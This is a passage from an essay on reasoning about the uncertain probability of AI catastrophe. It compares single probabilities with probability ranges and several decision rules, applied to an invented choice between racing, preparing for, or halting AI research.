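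On another reading, extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%. Alexander replies that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, and that inventing more peaceful stories about them doesn't make us safer. The scenarios on such a list are neither equally likely nor equally specific. Even if each of a hundred scenarios had a 1% chance, thirty of them could end in disaster, which would make the chance of disaster 30%. *Simple argument that AI poses danger* argues similarly that if AI brings rapid change that is hard to steer, someone can be agnostic about every particular source of risk and still think that things may go badly.

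The last reading is that we should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it. Alexander recalls early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, although nobody had yet studied the question. He is right that a lack of proof doesn't justify believing there is no danger, but a burden of proof is easier to defend as a rule about government power. A court acquits a defendant when the evidence is too weak to convict, without finding that he is innocent. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, leans towards applying the burden of proof this way, complaining that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state over an uncertain risk.

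Alexander's long quotation from Cowen skips the five paragraphs about stasis, which contain Cowen's reason for going ahead. Alexander's starship analogy is a poor test of that reason because nobody chose to bring the starship here. A better comparison is a patient with a worsening disease who is offered an untested drug. Not knowing what the drug does is no reason to refuse it if refusing is dangerous too.

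This is a respectable argument, but it still requires comparing the dangers of going ahead with those of holding back. Cowen does so when he says that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that cooperation is impossible and that a Chinese lead would be worse. If radical agnosticism applies to these predictions too, it no longer favours going ahead, and if it doesn't, people who worry about AI may also make predictions. Another option might be to go ahead on a smaller scale first, which Cowen leaves out by offering only a choice between stasis and the plunge.

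### Later statements and a challenge to bet

Cowen has continued to make predictions. Cowen and Balwit (2025), in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, foresee a possible age of unprecedented flourishing, along with a crisis about what it is to be a person. In 2026 a friend asked what could stop AI or significantly slow it down, and Cowen answered "Not much" in The Free Press. He could say that the direction is clear and only the consequences are unknowable, but that position is much less agnostic than radical agnosticism.

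He has also challenged the worriers to bet. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay out if the stock market falls a long way, and to keep the rest of their money invested. He argues that most bad scenarios include a stage of great alarm when they could cash in the options. He suspects that people who won't buy them don't really expect disaster.

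Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI safety mostly give bullish investment advice, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes deadly. *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, in the Hindustan Times, adds that there is little point in buying financial protection against a catastrophe if the sellers won't survive to pay out.

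Someone can sincerely put the chance of extinction at 20% and still have good reason not to buy an option that pays out in a market crash, because its value to her depends on how she expects the disaster to unfold. Suppose the option costs $1 and pays $50. If a quarter of the extinction cases begin with a crash in which money is still useful, she has a 5% chance of $50, which is worth $2.50, and she should buy. If only one in twenty does, the option is worth 50 cents and she should not.

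In 2023 Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. A year later he gave a 20% chance that AI would destroy all humans before 2100, a slightly different claim because it has a deadline. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The survey is some reason to doubt Cowen's description of the possibility as "distant", although the researchers have no record of forecasting such events.

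Alexander doesn't infer that companies should stop at once. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, reports that he has argued against companies halting alone while their rivals continue. So Cowen and Alexander both accept that stopping may not bring safety. They disagree more about whether a person can usefully say how likely a disaster is.

### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

Near the end of his 2023 reply, Alexander proposed that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. In his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he applied this rule to AI and wrote that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He argued that people find this absurd because they know a lot, for instance that most technologies do not destroy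 the world.

The rule is a case of the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide the possibilities. "AI kills everyone" and "AI doesn't kill everyone" get 50% each. If we divide the second into "people survive but lose control" and "people survive and keep control", extinction gets 33%.

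Alexander's invented words run into the same problem. Let "slithy" be another word that we don't understand. By his rule, "bloxors are greeblic and slithy" gets 50%, and so does "bloxors are greeblic but not slithy". If bloxors are greeblic, exactly one of these is true, so the chance that they are greeblic would have to be 100%, not 50%. He could reply that "and" and "not" give us some information about these statements. But a single word can have the same structure, as "bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man", and someone who doesn't know the word can't tell that it does.

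A forecaster of AI growth faces the problem with the feedback parameter, r. Suppose she knows only that r lies between 0.5 and 2. If she treats equal intervals of r as equally likely, the chance that r is above 1 is 67%. But she could just as well use 1/r, the number of doublings of research input it takes to double software efficiency, which also lies between 0.5 and 2. If she treats equal intervals of 1/r as equally likely, the chance that r is above 1 is 33%. Using the logarithm of r gives 50%. She is equally ignorant each time, and she has no basis in the models for preferring one scale.

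Alexander's objection to counting alien scenarios therefore applies to his own rule. Counting two outcomes is no safer than counting a hundred unless you have no more reason to expect one than the other. That condition holds in one of his examples, where someone arbitrarily labels the two sides of an unknown process "heads" and "tails" and doesn't tell you which is which. You have the same information about both labels, so 50% is reasonable, but this reasoning doesn't carry over to extinction and survival, which are not arbitrary labels.

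Because the rule fails, any such number must rest on a judgement, not on ignorance alone. These numbers can still be meaningful. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He states this as his own belief, and he may have reached it by weighing arguments.

### The case for a single number

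Alexander's practical reason for using numbers is that "unlikely" is also an estimate, only a vaguer one. Many people would call both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars unlikely, but a space agency would plan differently for each.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave a deeper reason in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He started from rules for consistent choice. One is that a rational person can compare any two options and ranks them consistently. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if two options give the same result in some situation, that result should not affect the choice between them. Savage proved that anyone who follows these rules and a few technical ones chooses as if she assigned exactly one probability to each event and maximised expected value.

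Her choices between two bets would reveal the number. She could choose between winning $100 if there is an intelligence explosion and winning $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She would rather bet on the explosion if only one ball is red, and on the urn if 99 are. If she can always compare the two bets, she switches somewhere in between. If she switches at 48 red balls, her credence in an explosion is 48%.

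Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that people whose credences break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. Philosophers call the losing set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an explosion and 60% to no explosion. To her, a ticket that pays $100 if there is an explosion is worth $60, and so is a ticket that pays $100 if there isn't. If she buys both at that price, she pays $120 and gets back only $100 in either case. If her credences add up to less than 100%, a bookmaker can make her lose by buying both tickets from her instead.

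Neither argument settles which number she should choose. Credences of 1% for an explosion and 99% against are as safe from a Dutch book as 48% and 52%. The Dutch book argument also assumes that she will buy and sell a ticket at the same price. The forecaster whose credence runs from 35% to 70% can set different prices. She might pay at most $35 for the explosion ticket and sell it for no less than $70, and pay at most $30 for the other and sell it for no less than $65. If she buys both at those prices, she pays $65 for a certain $100, and if she sells both, she collects $135 and pays out $100. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, even though she has no single credence.

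Forecasters' track records are more direct evidence that numbers are useful. Alexander cites Samotsvety, a forecasting team that wins contests, and studies finding that people who often use probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. He also reports that when the best forecasters say 23% instead of 20%, the extra precision carries information.

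A rough probability is almost as good as an exact one, and much better than one that is far off. Forecasters are usually scored by their average squared error, where lower is better. If events that happen 17% of the time get a forecast of 17%, the average score is 0.141. Rounding the forecast to 20% raises the score to 0.142, while a forecast of 83% raises it to 0.577.

These successes also come from questions that resolve, so forecasters can learn from their errors and others can check their accuracy. Long-range AI forecasts do not yet allow either, and nobody can check the calibration of forecasts about a unique event. Skill at forecasting politics may carry over to AI, but the record so far doesn't establish that it does.

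### The case for a range

Daniel Ellsberg challenged Savage's rules in "Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms" (1961). In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You draw one ball, and the table shows what each of four bets pays.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
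| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first preference implies that red, whose chance is one third, is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse. The two choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the bets within each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and the pairs differ only in what that amount is.

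This pattern of choices makes sense if a probability can be a range, because people choose the bets whose odds they know. The chance of winning is exactly one third with bet I, but anywhere from zero to two thirds with bet II. It is exactly two thirds with bet IV, but anywhere from one third to certainty with bet III.

Ellsberg reported that many thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after he explained the conflict, which suggests they weren't simply making a mistake, as in arithmetic. Howard Raiffa answered that you can remove the uncertainty about black and yellow by tossing a coin to decide which one to bet on. Your chance of winning is then exactly one third, the same as with red. This works only when you are free to pick the colour, and a government that faces a possible explosion can't choose whether r is above 1.

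Ellsberg's bets show how people choose, which may not reflect how strongly they believe something. Someone could assign black a probability of exactly one third and still dislike betting on unknown odds. The philosopher James Joyce addresses belief directly in "A Defense of Imprecise Credences in Inference and Decision Making" (2010). He argues that a single probability is more precise than thin evidence supports, and that a set of probability functions describes such evidence better.

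Alexander would disagree, since he thinks a probability needn't describe how much you know. You can give heads a 50% chance both for a coin you know is fair and for one whose bias you don't know, and anyone who wants to know how good your evidence is can ask. Someone with precise credences can also represent the difference in how she responds to new evidence. If she treats every possible bias of the unknown coin as equally likely, ten heads in a row should raise her credence that the next flip will be heads to 11/12, whereas for the fair coin it stays at 1/2.

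Joyce thinks this makes things worse. The same assumption implies that the chance of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses of the unknown coin is exactly 17/101, slightly more than the one-in-six chance of rolling a one with a fair die. On that assumption, someone who knows nothing about the coin would be making a mistake if she preferred a $100 bet on the die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows so little can be in a position to say that.

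This is a good objection, but the ends of a range can be just as arbitrary. The forecaster's range of 35% to 70% depends on her guess that the chance of an explosion is between 10% and 80% if her model is wrong. She could hardly explain why she chose those figures over 9% or 82%. A range makes a weaker claim than a single number, but choosing one still requires judgement.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

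Both sides have assumed so far that the forecaster can list what might happen. *Introduction* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who gave the price of copper in twenty years' time as an example of something about which "We simply do not know". A forecaster who cannot predict that price still knows what a copper price is, whereas people in 1450 could not have put a probability on a scientific journal or a mass-circulation newspaper, because they had no concept of either. Philosophers call this unawareness, and it is the most exact way to state Cowen's point about the printing press.

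Savage's theorem does not help here, because it assumes a complete list of the ways the world could be. People cite various theorems in support of Bayesian reasoning, the view that rational people hold probabilities and update them on evidence. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* similarly argues that none of these theorems fully covers a situation as complex as Einstein's.

One remedy is to add "something I haven't thought of" to the list of possibilities and give it, say, 20%. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson discuss how far this can work in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). People can learn which kinds of situation tend to surprise them, so the figure can be informative. But it is hard to say how the probabilities should change when someone identifies one of the surprises.

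Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an explosion, 30% to steady progress and 20% to something else. Then she thinks for the first time of a worldwide ban on AI research. One proposal is that she should make room for the new possibility but keep the ratio of explosion to steady progress at 5 to 3. That seems fine if the ban has no bearing on how software research works. But if she thinks instead of a shortage of chips for experiments, that counts against an explosion more than against steady progress, so the ratio should change. For reasons like this, Steele and Stefánsson reject the proposal as a general rule.

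In the 1940s the economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by how surprised people would be by each outcome, rather than by its probability. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a newly imagined outcome needn't change the ratings of the others. But if neither explosive AI growth nor its absence would surprise a minister, she has learned little about which to prepare for.

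Judging what the missing outcomes are worth is the harder problem. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the far future, can't avoid this problem, because they have never thought of most consequences of their actions, or have done so only vaguely. They can't assume that the unknown good and the unknown bad cancel out, and any exact estimate of the balance would be arbitrary. He concludes that their impartial goal gives them no clear reason to prefer one action to another.

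DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on how far ahead a person tries to look. A government that wants its hospitals and power grid to keep running for the next five years has far fewer consequences to consider, and has seen many of them before. His argument also gives no support to going ahead, because it applies equally to stopping. Andreoletti and colleagues treat the same uncertainty as a reason for caution, writing that ignoring unknown unknowns is "at best, irresponsible, and at worst, existentially disastrous".

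### What a range costs

A range of probabilities often doesn't settle a choice. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an explosion between 35% and 70%, and an emergency programme costs 50 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the explosion happened. The programme has an expected net loss of 15 at 35% and an expected net gain of 20 at 70%. If its cost falls to 45, these become a loss of 10 and a gain of 25, so the forecaster still can't tell whether to go ahead, even though the programme is cheaper. A forecaster with a single probability would rarely have this problem.

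Adam Elga, in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010), argues that ranges also allow choices that make no sense together. He describes someone who is offered two bets in a row and knows that both are coming. If the bets are on whether an explosion happens, she loses $10 on the first if it does and wins $15 if it doesn't. On the second, she wins $15 if it does and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees her $5. Someone with a single probability should accept at least one of them, because the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%.

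With a range of 35% to 70%, though, the first bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$6.25, and the second between −$1.25 and +$7.50. Each has a negative expected value at some probabilities in the range, so it seems she may turn down the first and then the second. She would then miss the certain $5 from taking both, although she knew in advance that both would be offered.

Defenders of ranges can answer that she should plan for both bets in advance, and that refusing both is a bad plan. Elga objects that once she has turned down the first bet, only the second is left. Someone with the same beliefs who had never heard of the first bet could reasonably refuse the second, and it is hard to see why a past bet should matter. People do have good reasons to stick to plans, so his objection isn't decisive. But it means that defenders of ranges also need a theory of planning, which a single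 credence doesn't require.

More information can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White (2010) uses a puzzle much like this one. The forecaster's credence that r is above 1 ranges from 35% to 70%. An insider who knows the answer writes it on the heads side of a fair coin and writes the false answer on the tails side. He then tosses the coin. Before the forecaster looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%. Suppose she sees "above 1". Then the coin landed heads if and only if r is above 1, so her credence in heads widens to 35% to 70%. If she sees "not above 1", it widens to 30% to 65%.

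She knows beforehand that one of these will happen. If she is cautious, she would pay $40 before looking for a ticket that pays $100 on heads, but would refuse it afterwards whatever she saw. So she has a reason to avoid looking, even for free. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, proved in 1967 that someone with precise credences who maximises expected value never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Joyce accepts that dilation happens but denies that it is a fault. Once she has seen the words, the truth of r would settle how the coin landed, and she has poor evidence about r.

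The widest possible range has a worse defect, which is that it prevents learning. Someone who treats every opinion about a coin's bias as permissible, however stubborn, still has a range from almost 0% to almost 100% for the chance of heads after a thousand heads in a row. To learn anything, she has to rule out some opinions before she has evidence against them. Total ignorance therefore fails as a starting point for a range, much as it did for a single number.

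### What remains in dispute

Philosophers still disagree about whether rational people must be able to compare every pair of options. If they must, Savage's argument for a single credence is hard to resist. If they need not, the indecision that comes with a range of credences may be an honest response to poor evidence, and the problem is how to act well despite it. Some followers of the philosopher Karl Popper reject both single credences and ranges. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* favours choosing the option that best survives criticism. But when every option faces a serious objection, a minister still has to ask which feared outcome is more likely.

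The dispute makes no difference to many decisions. A precaution that costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth taking if the chance of an explosion is above 10%, so everyone whose credence lies between 35% and 70% would take it. If the precaution costs 50, someone with a credence of 48% would refuse it and someone with 52% would accept it, though neither could defend their number over the other's. A person who keeps the whole range needs another rule for choosing in that case.

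## Which decision rules work without a single probability?

A person whose credence is a range still has to choose, and economists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so. These rules often lead to different choices. In an invented example, a government can let AI research go ahead at full speed, let it continue while preparing for an explosion, or halt it. The table gives the value of each result in arbitrary units.

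| Action | No explosion | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | −100 |
| Prepare | 8 | −12 |
| Halt | 0 | −5 |

The rules below work only if the choice of action doesn't affect which column is true. Troffaes (2007) calls this condition act-state independence in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. A halt might prevent an explosion, so "Explosion" means that AI research would explode if it went ahead at full speed. The government can't change whether that is true. Halting still leads to a loss of 5 in that case, perhaps because some research continues in secret.

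### Rules that use no probabilities

Under maximin, a rule that the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, the government chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −100, −12 and −5, so it halts research. Sniedovich writes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that the rule has since played a vital role in many disciplines.

Maximin ignores how likely the worst result is. Under this rule, the government would halt research even if the chance of an explosion were one in a billion. It would also halt if preparing were worth 8 million instead of 8 when no explosion occurs, because the worst result of preparing (−12) would still be worse than the worst result of halting (−5).

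*Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) reports Savage's objection that someone who follows this rule might ignore even extensive information. Suppose the government could buy a perfect forecast of whether research would explode. It could then go at full speed if the answer was no and halt if it was yes. The worst result would still be −5, the same as if it had halted without the forecast. A government that follows maximin would therefore pay nothing for a perfect forecast, which is odd when the main problem is a lack of evidence.

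Maximin makes more sense against an opponent who sees your choice and then picks the circumstances that hurt you most. A hacker might do that, but the feedback in AI research involves no such intent. Defenders of maximin can also argue that someone who knows nothing about the likelihoods has no basis for discounting the worst case. But few advisers know so little, since most would at least reject a probability of one in a billion.

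*The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) is the usual source for a different rule, minimax regret. An action's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any available action would have given in the same column. The best result is 10 (from full speed) without an explosion and −5 (from halting) with one.

| Action | Regret without an explosion | Regret with an explosion | Greatest regret |
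|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Prepare | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Halt | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under minimax regret, the government chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it prepares. It would also pay up to 7 for the perfect forecast, because its only regret would then be the price. But minimax regret doesn't always avoid Savage's objection. According to Sadler, Parmigiani argued in 1992 that the rule has the same flaw.

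Minimax regret also ignores likelihood. Another problem is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. Suppose someone proposes dismantling the country's data centres, which would be worth −40 without an explosion and 0 with one. The best result in an explosion rises from −5 to 0, so the greatest regret from preparing rises from 7 to 12, while the greatest regret from halting stays at 10. Dismantling has a greatest regret of 50, so the government doesn't choose it, but adding the option makes the government halt research instead of preparing.

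Lempert and two co-authors at RAND defend regret because decision makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, answer that it matters much more to keep irrelevant options from changing the decision. They also point out that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe, even though the regret would be zero. Their first argument is stronger here, because a proposal the government is going to reject shouldn't decide between the other two, while a loss that no action can prevent gives the government no reason to choose one action over another.

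### Rules for a range of probabilities

Now suppose the government's advisers agree that the probability of an explosion, p, is between 1% and 30%. The expected value is 10 − 110p for full speed, 8 − 20p for preparing and −5p for halting.

| Action | Expected value if p is 1% | Expected value if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8.9 | −23 |
| Prepare | 7.8 | 2 |
| Halt | −0.05 | −1.5 |

Maxmin expected utility applies maximin to expected values. For each action, the government finds the lowest expected value across the range of probabilities, then chooses the action whose lowest value is highest. The lowest values are −23, 2 and −1.5, so it prepares. If the government had no information, the range would run from 0% to 100%, and the rule would be the same as ordinary maximin.

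In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived this rule from requirements on choice, much as Savage did for expected utility with a single probability. A standard requirement is that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after each is mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option's payoff doesn't depend on which state of the world is true. They also require uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

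A mixture might be better because it can turn two bets with unknown odds into one with known odds, as Raiffa's coin toss does in Ellsberg's example. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people who meet their requirements and a few standard ones choose as if they had a set of probabilities and followed maxmin expected utility. This rule also fits the choices many people make in Ellsberg's example, because it ranks bets by their lowest possible chance of winning.

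Mogensen and Thorstad object that the most extreme probabilities have too much influence under this rule. In the government's case, every action gets worse as p rises, so each action's lowest expected value is at 30%. The government therefore ignores the lower end of the range and acts as if it were certain that p was 30%. If a single adviser persuades the others to extend the range to 60%, the lowest expected value of preparing falls to −4 and that of halting to −3, so the government halts.

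Maxmin expected utility can also select an option that is not the best at any probability. In an example from Troffaes, a coin has a chance of heads between 28% and 70%. The first option pays 2.35 whichever side comes up, the second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the third pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails. The rule selects the first option. But choosing the second with a probability of 80%, and the third otherwise, would pay 2.4 on average whichever side came up.

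E-admissibility avoids this by keeping only the actions that are best at some probability in the range. Troffaes credits it to I. J. Good and the philosopher Isaac Levi. Levi's *On Indeterminate Probabilities* is about choosing between rival policies in politics and economics as well as in games of chance. For the government, full speed is best when p is between 1% and about 2.2%, and preparing is best from there up to 30%. Halting is never best in the range, so the rule leaves full speed and preparing.

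The objection to this rule is that it rules out too few actions. It still permits full speed because of about 4% of the probability range, even though full speed has an expected value of −23 at the other end. Mogensen and Thorstad don't think the solution is to require an action to be best at every probability, because in cases like this one no action would qualify.

E-admissibility does have the advantage that its list of permitted actions can shrink but never grow as evidence narrows the range of probabilities. If the advisers could rule out probabilities below 3%, preparing would be the only permitted action. Maxmin expected utility usually selects a single action even when nobody knows anything about the probabilities, which can make a decision look better founded than it is.

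Comparing two actions at a time helps show how much of a recommendation comes from evidence and how much from caution. The economics paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. Preparing is better than halting at every probability from 1% to 30%, so nobody who accepts that range can object to ranking it higher. Ranking preparing above full speed depends on caution, because full speed is slightly better at the lowest probabilities.

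When E-admissibility permits two actions, a minister still needs a way to choose between them. She could apply a further rule, such as preferring the action with the better worst case, which would lead her to prepare.

In Elga's example, someone with a range of probabilities turns down two bets that would together guarantee a profit. Elga argued that no decision rule for ranges could forbid this. Other philosophers later found one that does, which he acknowledged in an erratum, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that their rule has counterintuitive results in other problems.

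### Finding the break-even probabilities

All rules of this kind depend on a range, and choosing that range requires judgement. In break-even analysis, the government starts with its decision and calculates the probabilities at which that decision would change.

Full speed and preparing have the same expected value when 10 − 110p = 8 − 20p, which gives p = 2/90, or about 2.2%. Preparing and halting have the same expected value when 8 − 20p = −5p, which gives p = 8/15, or about 53%. Full speed is best when p is below about 2.2%, preparing when p is between about 2.2% and 53%, and halting when p is above about 53%.

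An adviser who puts the probability at 5% and another who puts it at 50% therefore agree on what to do. With a range of 1% to 30%, the only open question is whether anyone has a good reason to believe that p is below 2.2%. That is much easier to discuss than whether p is 12% or 17%. The analysis doesn't always help. The forecaster whose credence runs from 35% to 70% still can't choose between preparing and halting, because the 53% threshold between them falls in the middle of her range.

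Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study in which Robalino and Lempert applied the same idea to climate policy, comparing a carbon tax with a combination of taxes and technology subsidies. The better policy depended on the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from classical assumptions about learning and returns to scale. They mapped which policy was better for each pair of probabilities and found that the combination was preferable when both were moderate or large. A reader can use the map without accepting an exact forecast of either probability.

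Helgeson describes a similar approach to planning the water supply of the Boston area. Brown and his co-authors began with the existing reservoirs and a target of meeting demand in full with 95% reliability. They worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would make the system miss the target. Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the climate was to be too dry, instead of forecasting everything in detail.

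As Helgeson also points out, this simplicity hides differences in severity. "Too dry" covers everything from a narrow miss to a severe shortage. Similarly, the figure of −100 for full speed has to stand for every kind of explosion, from a brief acceleration to a catastrophe. The break-even probabilities are only as reliable as that figure and the one for how much preparation would help.

### If preparation hardly works

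Suppose that preparation reduces the loss in an explosion only from 100 to 90, instead of to 12. Its expected value becomes 8 − 98p, and it is no longer the best action at any probability, because full speed is better when p is below about 17% and halting is better when p is above 8.6%. That leaves full speed and halting, which have the same expected value when 10 − 110p = −5p, or when p is about 9.5%.

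| Loss in an explosion despite preparation | Probabilities at which preparing is best |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.2% to 53% |
| 30 | 2.8% to 24% |
| 50 | 3.8% to 15% |
| 70 | 6.3% to 11% |
| 81 or more | None |

Preparing is the better choice at every probability from 5% to 25% only if it brings the loss below 81. If the remaining loss is 12, an adviser who puts the probability at 5% and one who puts it at 25% would both prepare. If the remaining loss is 90, only the adviser at 25% would.

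The results of the other rules change as well. With weak preparation, the greatest regrets are 95, 85 and 10, so minimax regret now selects a halt. Maxmin expected utility also selects a halt, because the lowest expected values are −23, −21.4 and −1.5. E-admissibility permits only full speed and halting, the two most opposed policies.

A more lenient rule, called maximality, rejects an action only if some other single action has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. It would permit a compromise such as weak preparation, because neither full speed nor halting beats weak preparation at every probability from 1% to 30%. Troffaes argues against this rule with his coin example, where maximality permits the certain 2.35 although the lottery that gives 2.4 on average is better. Weak preparation is open to the same objection, because a government that went at full speed with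 a probability of 85% and halted with a probability of 15% would have a higher expected value throughout the range. No government should settle AI policy by lottery, but the comparison shows that a compromise can be a poor choice when its safety measures hardly work.

The most important uncertainty may be about the policy rather than the forecast. Measuring r more precisely would help the government estimate p, but wouldn't show whether its emergency plans, security measures or powers to stop a company would work during an explosion.

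### Robust satisficing

The rules so far select the best action by some standard. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose robust satisficing instead. The decision maker first says what result would be good enough, then chooses the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Researchers who use computers to test policies against many possible futures often recommend something similar.

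In the original example, where preparation reduces the loss to 12, the government might require an expected value of at least zero. Full speed meets this standard when p is below about 9%, which covers 28% of the range from 1% to 30%. Preparing meets it everywhere in the range, and halting nowhere. The result depends on the standard, however:

| Lowest acceptable expected value | Full speed: acceptable share of the range | Prepare: acceptable share | Halt: acceptable share |
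|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 12% | 48% | 0% |
| 0 | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| −2 | 34% | 100% | 100% |

A government that insists on 8 goes at full speed, and one that accepts −2 can't choose between preparing and halting.

Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether a rule like this relies on probabilities after all. Saying that an action is acceptable in 48% of the range requires a way to measure the range, and the table gives every percentage point equal weight. If that means every value from 1% to 30% is equally likely to be correct, then the probability of an explosion is their average, 15.5%. The government could then use 15.5% to calculate expected value and would not need robust satisficing. Savage made this argument against assigning probabilities to probabilities.

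Mogensen and Thorstad suggest the reply that the shares would be probabilities only if exactly one value in the range were correct. Philosophers such as Joyce deny that exactly one is correct, because they think the whole range is the right response to poor evidence. A share then measures how widely the evidence supports an action, not how likely the action is to succeed. The reply is less convincing when researchers speak of "unknown" probabilities, as many do, since that suggests there is a correct value. Someone who counts possible futures instead of probabilities can't use the reply, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

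Sometimes the ranking is the same however the range of probabilities is measured. If zero is good enough, preparing is acceptable at every probability where full speed is acceptable, and at others too, so it ranks higher under any measure. On a logarithmic scale, for example, the share for full speed would be 65% instead of 28%, but the share for preparing would still be 100%. The choice of measure matters when each action is acceptable at some probabilities where the other is not.

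The rule's supporters also need to explain why an action should be good enough in as many cases as possible, rather than best in as many as possible. Herbert Simon, the economist who popularized satisficing, described people who examine options one at a time and stop when they find one that meets their needs. Stopping early saves effort, but that doesn't explain why a government that already knows all its options should settle for less than the best.

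Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason by comparing each probability in the range to a voter. Choosing the action that is best at the most probabilities, a rule Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, resembles an election in which each voter picks one candidate. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone, so the combination wins. If someone then splits the combination into two versions, one with a more generous subsidy, each may get 30%, and the tax wins although no voter has changed their mind. Anyone can split a policy this way, so the result depends on how someone happened to list the options.

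Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Supporters of the combination can approve both versions, so splitting it doesn't make the tax win. This works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays fixed when the list of options changes. Researchers who test policies by computer usually define the standard by regret, which depends on the other options, so the problem returns. Mogensen and Thorstad recommend a fixed standard instead.

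Their argument favors robust satisficing over Starr's rule, but they accept that other voting methods, which need no standard of acceptability, might be better still. Supporters of robust satisficing also can't point to a record of success, because the methods are recent and the policies will take decades to play out. The rule is easiest to defend when the standard marks a real limit, such as the number of patients a hospital system can treat. In the government example, no such limit explains why the government should require 0 rather than 5.

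### Averaging over the models

All of these rules have problems. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared such rules by the principles they satisfy. In *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, a paper on statistical decisions, Nordbrock (1974) lists eight desirable properties for a rule and says that no commonly used rule has them all.

Maxmin expected utility, maximality and E-admissibility all give the same answer as ordinary expected value when the range contains only one probability (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*). A Bayesian would reduce the range to one probability at the start. The philosopher John Broome takes this view of climate policy, though he accepts that the evidence there doesn't single out one set of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad quote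 his advice: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded."

An action can be best under someone's best guess but disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. If the government trusts a model that gives an explosion a 1% chance, for example, it goes at full speed. Compared with preparing, that gains 1.1 if the model is right but loses 25 if the true chance is 30%.

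A Bayesian can instead average the models' probabilities, weighting each model by how much she trusts it, rather than rely on her favourite. Suppose the only other model gives 30%. If she gives that model a weight of 5% and her favourite 95%, the average is about 2.5%, which is above the break-even point of 2.2%, so she prepares. Averaging therefore produces some of the caution that people hope to get from the other rules, without requiring her to assume that the most alarming model is right.

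She can treat doubts about the policy in the same way. Suppose she trusts the two models equally, so the probability of an explosion is 15.5%. She also thinks that if there is an explosion, preparation has a 50% chance of limiting the loss to 12 and otherwise limits it only to 90. The average loss in an explosion is then 51, which gives preparing an expected value of about −1.1. Halting has an expected value of −0.8 and full speed −7.1, so she halts. She would prepare if she thought preparation had a 60% chance of working.

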